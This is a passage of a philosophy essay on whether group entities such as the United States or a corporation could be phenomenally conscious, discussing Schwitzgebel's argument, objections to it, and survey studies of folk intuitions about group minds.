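Schwitzgebel imagines two kinds of alien. The first, supersquids, live in the oceans of a planet near the star Sirius, and each has a brain spread among its thousand tentacles. Their nerves carry light, so a supersquid can detach its limbs and send them across the sea while transceivers keep its thoughts as unified as before. Supersquids are as intelligent as people, and their philosophers write about dreams and emotions. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be mere prejudice, which he calls contiguism, to deny that a supersquid is conscious because there is water between its parts.

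The Antarean antheads are imaginary aliens that look like woolly mammoths. They move to Earth, attend our schools, win elections and admire Shakespeare, though they think at about a tenth of our speed. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects, each with its own senses and nervous system, and none of the insects knows who Shakespeare was. If antheads are conscious, a conscious being can consist of separate animals, some of which may be conscious too.

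The supersquids' relatives, the squidbits, are only about as intelligent as rabbits and scatter their limbs when a predator chases them. Schwitzgebel thinks that whatever justifies attributing experience to rabbits also justifies attributing it to squidbits. A conscious being could then be scattered, made of separate animals, and not very intelligent. He thinks the United States fits that description, unless it is more intelligent than his argument requires.

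### What a country does

Schwitzgebel asks why brains are conscious and chicken soup is not. Materialists usually point to complex information processing, flexible pursuit of goals, self-monitoring, and a history that gives inner states their meaning. He argues that the United States has all of these.

He first compares the number of connections in a brain with the amount of communication among people in the United States. A brain has about 10¹⁴ neural connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light receptors. Counting one eye per person, that makes about 3 × 10¹⁶ receptors. People spend most of their time looking at things that other people have made or arranged. If 1/300 of the stimulation reaching these receptors counts as communication, the total is also about 10¹⁴.

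This overstates how much people tell one another. When you read a letter, most of your active receptors are responding to the blank paper and the table underneath, while the writer chose only a few thousand characters. A wall that somebody painted decades ago also adds to the total, although nothing you do now can affect the painter's work. But Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't depend on the exact number. He points out that mice have fewer than 10⁸ neurons, and he accepts that a download wouldn't be conscious however many bits it contained.

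Organisation matters more to Schwitzgebel's case. The country's army marches around mountains in its way. The Census Bureau counts the population, the Pentagon monitors its own actions, and the State Department announces positions that other governments respond to. The country can easily report some of its internal states, such as who won the last presidential election, but not others, such as how many foreign spies work at the CIA. Schwitzgebel also thinks it has some claim to be an organism, since farmers feed it, soldiers defend it, and it split off from Great Britain somewhat like one cell splitting from another.

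The people who happen to post a letter this week also form a network, but they don't pursue goals or avoid dangers as a group, so Schwitzgebel's argument gives no reason to think their network is conscious. The argument applies to people exchanging messages only when the messages produce joint action, as in a government or an army. Schwitzgebel says he doesn't know whether it extends to a company such as Exxon-Mobil.

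### The step from rabbits to countries

To reach Schwitzgebel's conclusion, a materialist has to accept that experience depends on organisation described broadly enough to include aliens, that gaps between the parts don't matter, that one conscious being can contain others, and that modest intelligence is enough. Under integrated information theory's exclusion rule, one conscious being can't contain others in most cases. Someone who thinks experience requires neurons would deny the first claim. Schwitzgebel answers that it would be strange if, in a vast universe, only creatures with neurons had experiences. That is a good answer to anyone who insists on neurons, but a materialist could still require some other physical feature that supersquids share with us and countries don't.

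The weakest step seems to be the one involving the rabbit. People credit rabbits with experience because rabbits have brains and bodies much like ours, and they would credit supersquids because supersquids discuss their own dreams. A squidbit has no such brain or body and can't discuss its dreams, but it is related to a supersquid roughly as a rabbit is related to us. The United States has no brain like a rabbit's, its spokespeople talk about policy rather than what being a country feels like, and it has no more talkative relative that we already take to be conscious. Someone could therefore accept that every animal and alien in the story is conscious and still have no reason to think the country is, unless the features on Schwitzgebel's list are sufficient for consciousness in any system. He acknowledges that few materialists have considered groups, and that many of their theories cover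 only humans or vertebrates.

The philosopher Andy Clark argues that consciousness requires fast, synchronised exchange of a lot of information, as happens between neurons. People in a country don't affect one another in that way. Schwitzgebel replies by imagining planet-sized aliens whose thoughts involve delays of hours between one part and another. If they behaved as intelligently as we do, he thinks, we would have no good reason to deny that they were conscious. This is a fair objection to treating synchrony as necessary, but it doesn't show that a system without synchrony has enough of whatever else consciousness requires.

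Chalmers suggested another reply to Schwitzgebel in correspondence, without endorsing it. On this reply, a country's abilities come mainly from its members' abilities and only slightly from the relations between them. Suppose an anthead had just two little people in its hump, talking to each other. They would do nearly all its thinking, and it would be natural to say that the mammoth itself felt nothing. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit's visual system may detect a snake largely on its own and then pass on the result, so conscious animals also rely on capable parts. He adds that two people talking exchange far less information than 300 million do.

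His answer shows that a conscious system can have parts that do a lot of processing themselves. But a rabbit's visual system couldn't control the rabbit's behavior on its own, whereas one well-informed official could work out most of a foreign policy alone. Chalmers's suggestion also distinguishes the country from the letter-passing crowd, whose members only count and post, so a materialist who accepts it can deny that the United States is conscious without making the crowd any less likely to be conscious.

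Fred Dretske objected that a country represents things only because its conscious members do, much as a column of mercury indicates the temperature only to people who use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel replies that the members are parts of the country, not outside users. The insects in an anthead are also parts of it, and even if they had inner lives, the anthead's opinion of Shakespeare would still be its own.

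Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a narrower version of Putnam's ban on conscious parts, under which a group isn't conscious if it has conscious members who stand in a certain functional relation to the whole group. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that this principle might not exclude all actual groups, that it would make a group's experience depend on details inside its members' heads, and that it is ad hoc. The last objection is the most serious, and it also applies to Putnam's ban.

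### Acting together without feeling anything

A group can have aims and opinions without obviously having experiences. Suppose the three members of a water board vote by post on whether to replace a pipe. The board will order a new one if each of three claims wins a majority: the old pipe is dangerous, a new one would solve the problem, and the board can afford it. Ida doubts only that the board can afford it, Jon doubts only that the old pipe is dangerous, and Kay doubts only that a new one would solve the problem. Each claim gets two votes, so the board orders the pipe, although none of its members thinks it should.

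List, a philosopher who has written about such groups with Philip Pettit, thinks social scientists often have good reason to attribute beliefs and aims to a group and not just to its members, though he adds that group agency still has "individualistic" foundations. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018), he accepts that companies, courts and even states can be agents, but argues tentatively that they lack phenomenal consciousness. His argument draws on integrated information theory and is only as secure as that theory. The distinction between acting and feeling is more secure, because the board's decision follows from counting votes, and the count would be the same whether or not the board felt anything.

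Other philosophers doubt that groups are even agents. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency is a fiction. If it is, Schwitzgebel can't use a country's goals as evidence that it has a mind. But the causal relations between the people who pursue those goals would still exist, and a functionalist could still ask whether they are enough for experience.

According to *What it Might Be like to Be a Group Agent*, defenders of group consciousness also face a combination problem like that of panpsychists, who have to explain how tiny experiences could add up to one large one. The problem is hardest for someone who thinks a nation's anger consists of its citizens' feelings of anger. Schwitzgebel doesn't need to say that, because he argues that any experience a nation has depends on its organisation. He also says that a nation's anger, if it feels any, need not feel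 like a person's, because a nation has no arms to tense and no blood to rush to its head.

### Surveys about a company called Acme

Block's argument depends on the idea that a crowd could feel anything seeming absurd. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked non-philosophers about a more familiar kind of group, a company. They gave people ten sentences about it and asked how natural each one sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five concerned thinking, such as "Acme Corp. intends to release a new product this January", and five concerned experience, such as "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain". Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that the average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6 for the first kind and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the second. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness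 and don't apply it to groups, because of what groups are made of.

Sytsma and Machery suspect that people were thinking about behaviour instead. Joy may seem out of place in a company because a company can't smile, laugh or wag its tail. They tested students at the University of Pittsburgh, excluding two who were studying philosophy. Fifty-one students rated the original sentences and gave similar answers. Another 22 rated sentences about actions, giving "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" an average of 1.2 and "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" an average of 6.2. This doesn't prove that behaviour explains the ratings for joy and pain. If it does, a functionalist can agree with the students, who would be denying that Acme feels joy because it lacks the right causes and effects.

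Knobe and Prinz also described an enchanted chair that could think, make plans and complain. When people were asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, their average answer was 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme. A strange body doesn't stop people from attributing feelings. Knobe and Prinz took this as a sign that people resist attributing feelings to things made of other agents. Sytsma and Machery point out that the chair also behaves like an individual, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

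In another study, Knobe and Prinz compared sentences with and without the word "feeling". People found it natural to say that Acme "regrets its recent decision" but odd to say that it "is feeling regret". But only the first sentence says what the company regrets. When Sytsma and Machery included this information only in the sentences with "feeling", the ratings reversed, though the new differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

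| Wording | Regret | Upset | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "feeling", with a reason ("regrets its recent decision") | 6.1 | 5.3 | Knobe and Prinz |
| "Feeling", with a reason | 3.9 | 3.9 | Sytsma and Machery |
| No "feeling", without a reason ("regrets") | 3.2 | 3.0 | Sytsma and Machery |
| "Feeling", without a reason | 2.8 | 1.9 | Knobe and Prinz |

The two studies suggest that leaving out the reason lowered the ratings, and that adding "feeling" also lowered them when the rest of the sentence stayed much the same. The comparison is rough because different people took part in each study. In a further test, 48 students read a stockbroker's explanation of how a company could be depressed, in the sense of slowing down to reflect on its mistakes. They rated "is depressed" at 4.1 and "is feeling depressed" at 4.0. These near-equal ratings are weaker evidence against Knobe and Prinz than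 they appear, because "depressed" may already suggest a feeling.

Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, compared Americans with people in Hong Kong. Both samples were more willing to attribute feelings to individuals than to groups, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. The researchers conclude that group minds are "not an affront to commonsense" and criticise philosophers who reject functionalism because conscious groups seem implausible.

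People may also take a sentence like "The committee is worried" to mean only that its members are worried. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) argue in *Thinking things and feeling things* that people tend to understand statements about a group's mental states this way. If so, someone can accept "Acme intends to release a new product" without believing that Acme has a mind of its own, and the ratings are weak evidence of what people think about group minds.

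But that can't be the whole explanation. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, found that people sometimes attribute a mental state to a group but not to any of its members, as one might with the water board. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, found that people attribute intentions and blame to groups themselves. However, these findings mainly concern beliefs, aims and responsibility, and people may think that a company has a plan of its own but that only its employees can be miserable.

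That would fit four experiments by Rai and Diermeier (2015), in *Corporations are Cyborgs*. Participants thought companies could have intentions but couldn't feel pain. They became angry with companies that did wrong but had no sympathy for companies that were victims.

### What the answers can show

These studies give philosophers a reason to be careful about calling it obvious that a group feels nothing, because people's answers depend partly on how a sentence is worded and the strength of the reaction differs between cultures. The way a thought experiment describes a system may also matter. Adleberg (2013) argues in *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged* that understanding something as a mechanism inhibits people from seeing a mind in it. If she is right, Block's readers may doubt the toothache partly because they have just learned what every little man does.

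But even if everyone in Hong Kong and Pittsburgh agreed that Acme felt joy, researchers would have learned only how people use the word "joy" or what they believe about companies, not whether Acme felt any. None of the people they asked had observed its experiences or their absence.

We also can't learn much from the surveys about the letter-passing crowd. Unlike Acme, which has departments and a profit margin, the crowd has a part for every neuron and a robot that cries out when somebody hurts it. Someone who finds it odd to say that a company is in pain might answer differently after an hour with the robot. Americans are also parts of the United States, so asking them whether it is conscious would be like asking Cole's neurons whether he understands English.
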